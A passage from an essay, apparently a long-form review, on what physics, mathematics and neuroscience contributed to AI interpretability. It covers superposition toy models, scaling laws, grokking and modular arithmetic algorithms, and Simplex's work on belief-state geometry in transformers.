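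Kaplan also saw the value of starting with two features and one dimension. Physicists pride themselves on looking for the smallest case that still shows an effect. But Martin Wattenberg of Harvard independently had the same idea and introduced the model with exact losses, so the team would probably have studied the smallest case without Kaplan. Wattenberg would be the comparison we want if he had no training in physics, but we can't learn that from a list of contributions.

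Olah also worked at a company with many physicists, so he could have picked up their habits. If so, physics did contribute, but a laboratory would need only a few physicists for everyone to benefit. He could also have learned to expect sharp transitions from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Compressed sensing has well-known phase changes, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledge the parallel.

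The people who commented on the paper are closer to a comparison group. Most had seen the results before publication and reproduced parts of them without the team's code. Kshitij Sachan, an intern at Redwood Research, reported that the phase diagram looked quite different with other functions in place of the ReLU. Dan Mossing, a former neuroscientist, reproduced several of the main results with Jeffrey Wu when both were at OpenAI. A background in physics or neuroscience doesn't seem to have been necessary to understand the paper or to find something wrong or missing in it.

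The clearest transfer of a technical tool came from theoretical computer science. Elhage and colleagues had measured each feature's share of a dimension and found that the shares add up to roughly the number of dimensions when the features are packed efficiently, but they couldn't say why. Fred Zhang, a newcomer to interpretability who was a doctoral student in theory at Berkeley, recognised that the shares are nearly the same as leverage scores, which measure how much each row of a matrix matters to the whole. Leverage scores always add up to the rank of the matrix (here, the number of dimensions), and they equal the features' shares when the vectors are evenly spread out, which explains the total.

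### What Jermyn added

Jermyn also reproduced several of the results. The team thanked him for insights into the mathematics of the toy problem and credited him with coining the term "virtual neurons". His main contribution was *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, November 2022), which investigated whether training could produce neurons that each respond to a single feature. Researchers call these neurons monosemantic and those that respond to several unrelated features polysemantic.

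They changed the toy model so that they could vary the number of neurons independently. In the standard version, a fixed random matrix compressed 512 features into 64 dimensions, and a layer of neurons had to recover them. Each feature was active with probability 1/64, so an input had eight active features on average. They presented each feature alone and counted a neuron as monosemantic if more than 99.9 per cent of its total response came from one feature.

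When the layer had 1,024 neurons, networks trained at different learning rates (the size of the adjustments made during training) ended up with the same loss, but their neurons responded to the features very differently. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic.

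The monosemantic neurons all had a moderately negative bias, so Jermyn and colleagues started every bias at a negative value to see whether the network would settle into the monosemantic arrangement. They estimated the typical size of a neuron's input as the square root of the feature density, here 1/8, so a bias of −1 would comfortably outweigh it. But with that bias no neuron would respond to anything and training would stall, so they added a slight pull that slowly shrank the biases until the neurons began to respond. They switched the pull off for the second half of training so that it wouldn't distort the result. Every learning rate they tried then led to a highly monosemantic network.

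The approach looks like an astrophysicist's, though the paper doesn't say which of its three authors did what. They found a regularity, used a rough estimate to set the scale of an intervention, and checked that the result held when they changed the distribution of the features. They also acknowledged what they didn't understand, including the algorithm that the most polysemantic networks used. Schiefer had already helped discover the shapes in the earlier paper, so he would be as likely a source for the approach as Jermyn.

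In a comment on the earlier paper, Jermyn and colleagues suggested that monosemanticity may not hurt performance, at least in some limits, but the networks that support this had about twice as many neurons as features. In a language model, the features probably far outnumber the neurons. Elhage and colleagues note, for example, that a language model has information about several of them, although their names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. Giving every such feature its own neuron would require an enormous layer, and when Jermyn and colleagues tried a simple way of reducing the computation large layers need, performance fell substantially. Even in the toy setting, a harder task (computing absolute values) needed a higher learning rate or a weaker pull on the biases, in addition to the negative starting values.

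### Which predictions held in larger models

Toy models are useful because researchers create the features themselves and so know the right answer. When a toy network stores five features as a pentagon, they can tell that the pentagon is in the network and not only in their interpretation. This let Elhage and colleagues show that superposition really occurs in a neural network and isn't just a convenient way to describe one.

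The argument against toy models is that the researcher chooses their assumptions. The toy inputs consist of separate features that are sparse and mostly independent, and the model is trained to reconstruct them. A language model's inputs may not divide so neatly into features, and it is trained to predict text instead. A toy model shows what would happen if language had the same structure as the toy data, but only measurements on real models can show whether it does.

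Some behaviour of the toy models matches that of real models. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that, in a version that computed absolute values, every neuron was monosemantic when the features were active 30 per cent of the time, and all were highly polysemantic when the features were active 0.1 per cent of the time. Between those levels, many neurons responded strongly to one feature and weakly to several others, like neurons researchers had already seen in language models. The match is encouraging because nobody built it into the toy model, but it's weaker evidence than a successful prediction, since the team knew about those neurons when deciding which results to highlight.

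A transformer trained on the board game Othello provided a stricter test of the toy model's assumption that networks represent features as directions. Wattenberg and others found that the network tracked the board, but they could read the squares only with a small neural network, not with a weighted sum, which seemed to contradict the assumption. Olah argued that the network might still represent features as directions, but different features from those the researchers had looked for. Neel Nanda then found that the network recorded whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. A weighted sum could read this, and shifting the activations along the corresponding directions made the network play moves that were legal on the altered board.

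Olah had made the prediction when the evidence pointed the other way, so it could easily have failed. Its success supports the assumption about directions but has no bearing on the phase changes or the shapes. There is also some risk that a researcher could keep rescuing the hypothesis indefinitely by looking for different features. That worry is less serious here because the second set of features was simple and worked straight away.

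The assumption also seems incomplete. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that some features in language models are spread over several layers, whereas the toy model has one compressed layer and gives each feature a single direction in it. They also list as an open problem that current methods for splitting networks into parts have weak theoretical foundations. More than two years earlier, the toy model had offered a theory of what those parts might be.

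Elhage and colleagues expected superposition, and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, to generalise to real networks. They were much less sure about the geometric shapes and the sudden jumps during training. The shapes are also hard to test for, because real features differ in importance and often occur together, and both of these distort the shapes even in the toy model. Failing to find pentagons in a language model would therefore be only weak evidence against the theory.

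*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) supports one of the toy model's basic results and complicates another. Its toy models had 1,000 features, some more frequent than others. Across a range of model sizes and data distributions, the length of each feature's direction was close to 0 or 1, so a network still tended to store a feature almost fully or hardly at all, and it favoured the frequent ones. But the amount of superposition also depended heavily on weight decay, a common training setting that keeps a network's weights small.

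The 2022 phase diagram has no axis for training settings. Jermyn and colleagues had already found that the learning rate could change how features were assigned to neurons without changing the loss. Together, these results suggest that the sparsity and importance of features aren't enough to predict how a language model stores them. One would also need to know how its developers trained it, which companies often don't publish in detail.

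Interference has turned out to be a bigger problem than it looked. In the 2022 toy model, two unrelated features that share a dimension have a non-zero entry linking them in the matrix *W*ᵀ*W*, a small error that the ReLU could mostly filter out. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider such connections a central obstacle to understanding a model's circuits in general, as opposed to explaining its behaviour on one example. They had studied single examples mainly to avoid these connections. They returned to toy models to investigate the problem, presumably because there they could tell which connections were real.

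Jermyn had first explored training networks to be monosemantic, but by then Anthropic's researchers had instead used sparse autoencoders to extract features from ordinary language models. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had earlier tried the method on toy data and recovered almost exactly the features they had put in. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive, possibly because their autoencoders were too small or hadn't trained for long enough.

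Applying sparse autoencoders to a large model took skills that had not come from astrophysics or work on toy models. Jermyn wrote in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that *Scaling Monosemanticity*, his team's paper on doing so, would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without research engineers solving very hard engineering problems.

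## Grokking studied by physicists and by a mathematician

Physicists brought the habit of building toy models to AI. They also brought phenomenology, which means fitting laws to measurements before anyone can explain why the laws hold. The best-known phenomenological result in AI is a set of scaling laws for language models, which the physicist Jared Kaplan helped find before he co-founded Anthropic.

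### Scaling laws and gas laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. The training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. With enough data and training, the loss *L* depended on the number of parameters *N* through a power law:

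$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

In a power law, multiplying *N* by a fixed factor always multiplies *L* by a fixed factor, so the graph is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, so halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. The team found similar laws for the amount of data (exponent 0.095) and computing power (exponent 0.050).

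The shape of the network hardly affected its performance. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of a model with 48 narrower ones. But when the researchers counted the parameters that store each token's starting list of numbers, performance seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on size. When they left those parameters out, models of different depths fell on nearly the same line, and finding a variable that lines up the data in this way is a large part of phenomenology.

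The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its individual molecules. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that their scaling laws were analogous, because they relate a model's performance to its size regardless of most of its other details. Physicists eventually used statistical mechanics to derive the gas laws from the motion of molecules. Kaplan and colleagues hoped for a similar theory of language models but acknowledged that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws. Yao considers scaling laws AI's counterpart to Boyle's law, and early laws of that kind were enough to guide work on the heat engine.

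The theory still doesn't exist. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) put scaling laws in the same category as the laws of Boyle, Kepler and Hooke, but list predicting them as an open problem in the field. The *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) can only speculate about an underlying statistical mechanics.

The comparison with gases also has limits, because the same gas constant works for every dilute gas, whereas *N*ᶜ depends on how the developers split text into tokens. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), different experiments can give different slopes, so a scaling law is a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) reports that later researchers added a constant to the formula because this improved the fit.

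Kaplan and colleagues had expected something like this constant, because nobody can predict text perfectly, so the loss can't fall to zero. They also used their laws to estimate the model size at which the laws must fail. At around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, the law for computing power predicted a lower loss than the law for data allowed.

It's less clear how much of this to credit to physics. Kaplan and colleagues cite studies from 2001 that had found power laws relating performance to the amount of data. Their contribution was to measure model size, data and computing power together and combine the results into equations that others could use for planning. One would hope for this kind of work from a physicist, but the paper had ten authors, and we can't tell from it which of them had the idea.

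### Grokking as a phase of learning

Scaling laws describe how well a network performs, not how it works, so on their own they aren't interpretability. Grokking, a network's delayed move from memorising its training examples to solving new ones, is a more useful case because researchers have studied both its effect on performance and how it works. Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in small transformers that learned arithmetic. The networks soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on new questions for a long time before improving abruptly.

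Most of the later research uses modular addition, also called clock arithmetic. Modulo 5, for example, 3 + 4 = 2, because 7 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), Liu, Kitouni and colleagues studied when a network generalises and why it takes so long. All six, including Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark, listed MIT's physics department as their affiliation. They built an effective theory, which in physics means a simplified model of a complicated system that keeps only what matters for the question.

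They began with a toy model that learned ordinary addition. It assigns each number a position in space (its embedding), adds the positions of the two numbers, and passes the result to a decoder network, which outputs the answer. Suppose the decoder has learned from the training examples that 6 + 8 is 14. If the positions of 5 and 9 add up to the same point as those of 6 and 8, the decoder will also get 5 + 9 right without having seen it. The four positions then form a parallelogram. With enough parallelograms, all the numbers have to lie along an evenly spaced line, and the model can do every sum.

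The effective theory leaves out the decoder and treats the positions as particles that pull one another into parallelograms. They move so as to reduce

$$\ell_{\text{eff}} \;\propto\; \frac{\sum \lvert E_i + E_j - E_m - E_n\rvert^2}{\sum_k \lvert E_k\rvert^2}$$

where *E*ᵢ is the position of the number *i*, and the upper sum covers training examples with the same answer, *i* + *j* = *m* + *n*. If there are too few examples, the positions can satisfy all these conditions without forming a line. For ten numbers, the theory put the threshold at about 40 per cent of the 55 possible sums. When Liu and colleagues trained real networks, the number of steps needed to form the line also rose sharply near 40 per cent. The theory correctly predicted that grokking would take less time with more data, though it matched the trend better than the exact numbers.

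They then varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay and drew phase diagrams, as a physicist might for ice, water and steam. They sorted the training runs by whether accuracy reached 90 per cent within 100,000 steps:

| Phase | Learns the training examples | Solves new examples | Delay between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
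| Memorisation | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

Grokking occurred at training settings between those that produced comprehension and those that produced memorisation, so Liu and colleagues concluded that it probably results from badly chosen settings. In a transformer that added modulo 53, they eliminated the delay in generalising by randomly switching off many of the decoder's units during training. They also produced grokking in a network that classified images of handwritten digits, which showed that it wasn't peculiar to arithmetic.

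I put more weight on the threshold than on the phase diagrams. Comprehension and grokking differ only in whether the delay exceeds 1,000 steps, a number the researchers chose, whereas the melting point of ice doesn't depend on a chosen cut-off. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) later claimed to derive the connection between grokking and phase transitions from first principles. It noted that earlier analytical predictions had mostly covered networks with a single trainable layer.

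### How a network adds modulo 113

When the MIT group's transformer began to generalise, the positions of its numbers formed a circle. The effective theory, which was about lines, didn't explain how the network used the circle. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked that out for a similar network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Neel Nanda, who trained in mathematics, did most of the research.

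"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" describes a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113 on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it answered nearly all the other pairs correctly. Fourier transforms of its weights showed that the embeddings used only six frequencies to any significant extent, five of which mattered later in the network.

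The algorithm turns addition into rotation. It's easiest to follow modulo 5, where the numbers 0 to 4 sit 72° apart on a circle. To add 3 and 4, the network represents 3 by the cosine and sine of 216°, and 4 by those of 288°. It then combines them using the identities

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y, \qquad \sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y$$

This gives about −0.81 and 0.59, the cosine and sine of 144°, which is where 2 sits. Finally, the network scores each possible answer *c* by how close it is to that point:

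$$\text{score}(c) = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi(a+b-c)}{5}\right)$$

The score is 1 for *c* = 2, about 0.31 for 1 and 3, and about −0.81 for 0 and 4, so the network answers 2.

Modulo 113, going round the circle at only one speed would leave very little margin, because the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998. The real network therefore uses five different speeds and adds up the scores. Each speed has different near misses, so only the right answer scores highly at all five.

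Nanda and colleagues tested this by changing the network. When they removed everything from its output except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise. Removing any one of the five greatly increased the loss. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, which increased the loss by only 3 per cent. These results are stronger evidence than the periodic patterns alone, which could have been a by-product of some other method.

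Once they knew the algorithm, they could track its development during training. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how badly it did on its training examples without them. In the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training examples. From 1,400 to 9,400, it steadily built the trigonometric circuit, but its answers to new questions stayed poor because the memorised solution interfered. From 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised solution, and performance on new questions suddenly improved.

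Liu and colleagues could estimate how much data the toy model would need, but they didn't explain how a transformer computed the answer. Nanda and colleagues explained that computation, though they acknowledged that they could not predict when the jump would happen.

Academic training probably wasn't the only reason the physicists and the mathematician asked different questions. Tom Lieberum, whose background the paper doesn't give, noticed the periodicity inside the network. Nanda had also worked with Chris Olah at Anthropic, and wrote that the investigation would never have happened without Olah's mentorship. The groups weren't fully independent either. The MIT paper cites an earlier write-up by Nanda and Lieberum, and Nanda's team thanks Michaud.

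### A second algorithm for the same task

Nanda and colleagues had found similar results in networks with other depths and moduli, but transformers can also learn modular addition another way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the known algorithm the Clock and discovered another, the Pizza, in networks that added modulo 59.

The Clock has to multiply cosines and sines, which the attention block can do. Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it no longer depended on the input, and the network still learned to add. It took the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. For any given answer, these midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line, or the pair of pizza slices around it. This requires absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs.

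The Pizza's score has an extra factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are:

$$\text{score}(c) = \left|\cos\left(\frac{\pi(a-b)}{p}\right)\right| \cos\left(\frac{2\pi(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

Only the Pizza's score for the right answer depends on the difference between the two inputs. Modulo 5, the sums 1 + 1, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 all equal 2. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 each time, while the Pizza gives it 1, 0.81 and 0.31. In the network with fixed attention, the scores varied with the difference between the inputs, as they do in the Pizza. After the researchers isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's output and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

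The Pizza algorithm works poorly when two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. The network got 33 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91 per cent with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle aren't opposite on the others.

Zhong and colleagues then varied how much the attention depended on the input, from not at all to fully. As the dependence increased, networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, with wider networks switching at a greater dependence. More surprisingly, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, arranged their numbers in circles at all. The others also learned to add perfectly, by methods the researchers left for future study.

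The account of Nanda's network still held, but most of the networks in the new study worked differently. Two of the four people who found this, Liu and Tegmark, came from the MIT physics group, and Liu shared first authorship with Ziqian Zhong. The paper lists only MIT as the affiliation for Zhong and Jacob Andreas, so their training is unclear. Liu and Tegmark's 2022 paper had already mentioned "pizza slices" as something the effective theory didn't cover.

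I think this is the best evidence in the grokking research that a habit from physics helped. The MIT group had already varied a setting and mapped where the behaviour changed in 2022, and here the same approach revealed something that careful study of one network could not. But machine learning researchers also routinely vary settings, so a group without physicists might have found the Pizza algorithm soon afterwards.

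Later work has moved back towards a single explanation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the different solutions are versions of one abstract algorithm. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) describes a claim of this kind, by McCracken and colleagues, that the networks use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 must be 8. Similarly, each frequency in the network would narrow down the answer, and together they would determine it.

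### The dispute over permutations

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tried to extend the trigonometric algorithm beyond addition by studying networks that combine permutations. A permutation reorders a set of objects, and applying two in a row gives another permutation. Five objects have 120 permutations, so the network has to learn 14,400 combinations.

In their account, the network represents each permutation as a matrix and combines permutations by multiplying their matrices. Rotations can also be written as matrices, so adding angles on a circle is a special case. The result would be elegant because a single mechanism would explain how networks learn many different operations.

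Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They plotted the input to each neuron's ReLU and found that, for almost every neuron, it took only a few distinct values. Each value corresponded to a coset, which in the simplest case is the set of all permutations that put a particular object in a particular position.

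One such neuron might test whether object 1 ends up in position 5. It adds a number that depends on the first permutation to a number that depends on the second, and the two cancel exactly when the combined permutation puts the object there. If the sum is positive, the neuron fires, which rules out that placement. Knowing which of the 25 possible pairings of object and position hold is enough to identify any permutation of five objects.

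Better knowledge of mathematics wouldn't have been enough to settle this. Both teams used the version of the Fourier transform that mathematicians developed for groups such as permutations. Stander and colleagues found the cosets by looking closely at the neurons, then tested their account with causal experiments. They listed affiliations at EleutherAI, Brown University and the University of Geneva, but not what they had studied. They concluded that doing interpretability and being confident of the result is "incredibly difficult" even on a problem this simple and well understood.

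Their coset explanation was itself incomplete. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tested explanations by whether they could shorten a proof that the network is accurate. If a neuron takes the same value across a whole coset, a proof needs to check only one permutation per coset. But the coset explanation left so much about the network unspecified that it gave no useful guarantee of accuracy. A third explanation, based on what the paper calls ρ-sets, gave useful guarantees for most of the networks. The neurons may still behave as Stander and colleagues described.

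### Whether mathematics only arrives afterwards

Some people who follow this research complain that mathematics mostly adds rigour after the fact, or produces narrow models of things experimenters have already seen. Predicting that a network would learn trigonometry would have been more impressive than calling it natural once someone had found it doing so.

Mathematicians reasonably reply that new abstractions usually begin as reactions to known results and only later lead to generalisations and predictions, as has often happened in mathematical physics. Nobody knows how to skip the first stage. On this view, asking for predictions straight away dismisses the work that would make them possible. They also admit that the work is slow, that few people are doing it, and that a theorem about a toy network may not address the hard part of understanding a capable AI.

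Networks learn modular multiplication as readily as modular addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that these networks should be analyzed with a version of the Fourier transform for multiplication, which shows that their embeddings use only a few frequencies. Earlier researchers had used the ordinary transform and found every frequency present, which made the algorithm look messier than the one for addition.

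The reason is that logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and this also works modulo a prime. Modulo 5, raising 2 to the powers 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives 1, 2, 4 and 3, so the logarithm of 3 is 3 and the logarithm of 4 is 2. Multiplying 3 by 4 means adding these logarithms to get 5, which is equivalent to 1 because the powers repeat every four steps. The answer is therefore 2 to the power 1, which is 2, the remainder when 12 is divided by 5.

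This still came after other researchers had been puzzled by the result, so the critics could count it as another case of mathematics coming late. But Liu and colleagues had noted in a 2022 appendix that their treatment of addition could also apply to modular multiplication, because the two have the same structure. Anyone who had followed that up could have predicted which transform would work. I think this favours the mathematicians' reply, although physicists made the remark.

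Researchers are also trying to make predictions more directly. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) reuses Stander and colleagues' set-up and aims to compute where training will end before it begins. Simon and colleagues, who include Michaud, want a "learning mechanics" that makes quantitative predictions about training and would relate to interpretability as physics does to biology. However, they expect it to break down for many small or specially constructed networks, and the networks that grok modular addition are both small and specially constructed.

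### Later findings and large models

Researchers now mostly agree that gradual progress underlies the sudden jump, but they disagree about what drives it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a kind of lottery in which frequencies compete within each neuron, and the winner depends on the neuron's random starting values. Weight decay then prunes the losing frequencies, which supports Nanda and colleagues' view of the final phase. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) instead proposes that the central mechanism is a phase transition in the network's complexity, and treats the linear structure that Liu and colleagues emphasised as one specific sign of it.

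*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) goes further and suggests that grokking sharpens an algorithm the network already has. Its networks learned from examples with so many wrong answers that the networks got only 0.40 per cent of sums right. The researchers read off the timing of the waves in these networks' weights and built idealised networks with the same timing, which got 95.8 per cent right. The original weights clearly contained the timing information, but the idealised networks also relied on the researchers' knowledge of how the algorithm should work, so I hesitate to say that the original networks already had the algorithm.

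Whether grokking matters for large language models is much less certain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that it might, because developers are running out of high-quality text and grokking suggests that training for longer on the same data could produce real understanding. But the delay depends on having little data. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), which used 20 per cent of the possible sums modulo 97 for training, reports that networks generalise without the delay when trained on larger fractions. Nanda and colleagues had found the same. Their network also needed thousands of passes through fewer than 4,000 short examples, and that many passes through a language model's training text would be extremely expensive. Unlike arithmetic, much of what a language model learns also has no exact rule to find.

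The trigonometric algorithm has so far been more useful than grokking itself for understanding large models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) drew on Nanda's work to look for such an algorithm in ordinary language models, and found that they represent numbers along a helix, which combines a line with several circles. In one model, feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 built the helix for the sum, and later blocks turned it into an answer. At some layers, a helix with 9 parameters described the model's activations better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

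A pattern from a one-layer network also turned up in language models, which is a success for studying small systems. The researchers concluded that all three models they studied use the Clock. But a model using the Pizza would also represent the sum on a circle, only less strongly for some pairs of numbers, so finding the helix for the sum doesn't by itself show which algorithm produced it.

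## A physicist and a neuroscientist bring in a theory of prediction: Simplex

The MIT physicists working on grokking built a theory for the network they were studying. Adam Shai and Paul Riechers instead started with computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that physicists had been developing for decades, and asked what it implied for transformers. They founded a research organisation, Simplex, to work on that question.

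### Two people who doubted it would work

Shai earned his doctorate at Caltech and, according to MATS, studied the neural basis of intelligent behaviour for over a decade, most recently at Stanford. He trained rats on simple tasks and recorded from their brains to learn how expectations affect visual processing. In episode 36 of the AXRP podcast (2024), an interview with both founders, he recalls talking to ChatGPT about a week after its release, while still running these experiments.

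Shai had assumed that intelligent behaviour needed some special feature of brains, such as recurrence (loops that feed a network's activity back into it) or the elaborate branching of real neurons. A transformer has no such branches, signals pass through its layers only one way, and much of what it computes is linear. He thought the design wasn't interesting enough to produce the behaviour he was seeing. He told Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, that his intuition "seemed to be completely incorrect here". Ten years of neuroscience had given him firm expectations about which mechanisms matter, and those expectations misled him about transformers.

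Riechers has a master's degree in electrical and computer engineering and a doctorate in theoretical physics, both from the University of California, Davis. He then spent five years as a research fellow in Singapore, according to MATS. At Davis he belonged to the group of Jim Crutchfield, who led the development of computational mechanics. Riechers says that around 2016 the group regarded neural networks as unprincipled, because people were cramming data into them without knowing what they were doing.

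Neither Shai nor Riechers expected computational mechanics to apply to transformers. Shai had come across the theory years earlier and talked about it so much that he annoyed his labmates, but he never found a use for it. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had met Shai at an event, pushed them to reconsider. He wrote to Riechers, unprompted, to say that computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety. Riechers explained that it wasn't, because the theory dealt with dynamics and transformers had no loops. Shai had raised the same objection.

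They changed their minds when they saw that a transformer has dynamics of a kind that run along the text. Each new token gives the network something to update, even though no signal travels backwards through the layers. Shai then helped Riechers with the details of the architecture, and they began working with Sarah Marzen, who had published on computational mechanics with Crutchfield. Riechers gave up the prospect of a tenured post in Spain, and in 2024 he and Shai set up Simplex with support from two fellowship programmes. The Astera Institute's *AI safety* describes Simplex as the institute's largest effort to make AI safer by understanding intelligence.

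### Why prediction is harder than generation

A hidden Markov model is a machine that moves at random between states and emits a token at each move. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a machine that emits a 0, then a 1, then either a 0 or a 1 at random, over and over. The machine needs only three states to run, but someone who starts watching at an arbitrary moment also has to work out where in the cycle it is.

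Suppose an observer sees 0 and then 1. Only one position in the cycle allows this, so the random digit must come next. If the observer sees 1 and then 0 instead, the machine is equally likely to emit its fixed 0 or its fixed 1 next. After either pair, then, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 following the first pair, and has a 3/4 probability of being 1 following the second. An observer who remembered only the odds for the next digit would therefore predict the one after it less accurately.

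For this reason, computational mechanics merges two histories only if they give the same odds for the entire future. When the machine is known, the observer can keep track of everything relevant with a belief, which is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. After a token *x*, the belief η becomes

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

The entry in row *i* and column *j* of the matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a machine in state *i* emits the token *x* and moves to state *j*. The numerator gives the joint probability of the token and each new state. The denominator is the sum of these probabilities (**1** is a column of ones), so dividing by it makes the new belief sum to 1.

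The main experiment used a machine called Mess3, which has three states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter belonging to the state it has reached with probability 0.85, and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. The chance of staying in the first state and emitting A is thus 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. The whole matrix for A is the table of moves multiplied by the odds of an A in each new state:

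$$T^{(A)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.05 & 0.05\\ 0.05 & 0.9 & 0.05\\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.85 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0.075 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0.075\end{pmatrix}$$

An observer who knows nothing starts with the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first letter is A, the numerator is a third of each column's sum, which is (0.283, 0.025, 0.025). Dividing these by their total, 1/3, gives the new belief (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).

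Suppose the next letter is B. The matrix for B is the same with the first two states swapped, and multiplying by it gives (0.0579, 0.0967, 0.0085). Dividing by the total, 0.1632, gives the new belief, (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). The observer now favours the second state, but not strongly, because the machine seldom moves and the B may have been a stray letter from the first state. The order of the letters matters, since B followed by A would have given (0.593, 0.355, 0.052).

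Three probabilities that sum to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. (Mathematicians call the triangle and its higher-dimensional versions simplices.) Each of the three letters has a fixed rule that moves every point, squeezing the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted copy. Applying these rules repeatedly produces copies inside copies, which form a fractal. An observer of a machine with three states can therefore pass through infinitely many different beliefs about its state.

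Shai considers this the main conceptual lesson he took from the theory. People in his part of neuroscience often described the cortex as a predictive model, but they pictured a model that generates things and treated inference as a side issue.

### The fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues could calculate the fractal from the matrices alone. They then trained a small transformer, with four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers, to predict the next letter in sequences from Mess3. The training data contained only the letters, not the hidden states that generated them.

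After training, the researchers fed the model every possible sequence up to its limit of ten letters and recorded the residual stream at the last layer. For each hidden state, they used linear regression to find the weighted sum of the 64 activations that came closest to the correct probability. When they plotted the results in the triangle, they saw the fractal. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, so the estimated probabilities were typically off by about 0.02.

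A regression with 64 inputs has some freedom to produce the shape a researcher is looking for, so the team ran controls. They shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, which kept the fractal as the target but broke its link to what the network had read, and the regression then put every point near the centre of the triangle. When they fitted the regression to only 20 per cent of the data, it did nearly as well on the other 80 per cent. The fractal was absent at the start of training and sharpened gradually, so the network must have learned it.

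These controls show that the pattern is real, but it's less surprising than the picture makes it look. In Mess3, the probability that the next letter is A is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of the first state, and the same formula links the other two letters to the other two states. Anyone who knows the correct probabilities for the next letter can therefore calculate the belief exactly. Even without computational mechanics, it follows that a network that predicts well has to carry that information to its last layer in some form.

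A second process emits two random binary digits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It gave a better test because many of the 36 possible beliefs about its five hidden states give the same odds for the next digit. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between beliefs in the transformer's representation matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match). They matched the distances between the next-digit odds with an R² of only 0.31. The transformer was therefore keeping distinctions between beliefs that it didn't need to predict the next digit.

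However, they could recover these beliefs only by combining the activations of all the layers. Shai told AXRP that the team had not been looking for this but that the theory explains it. By the last layer, the network has only the next digit left to predict, so it can drop everything else. The explanation is sensible, but it came after the result. Combining layers also gave the regression at least 256 inputs, while there are only about 2,000 binary sequences of up to ten digits. The shuffling and the 20 per cent test described above were for Mess3 but would have been more useful here.

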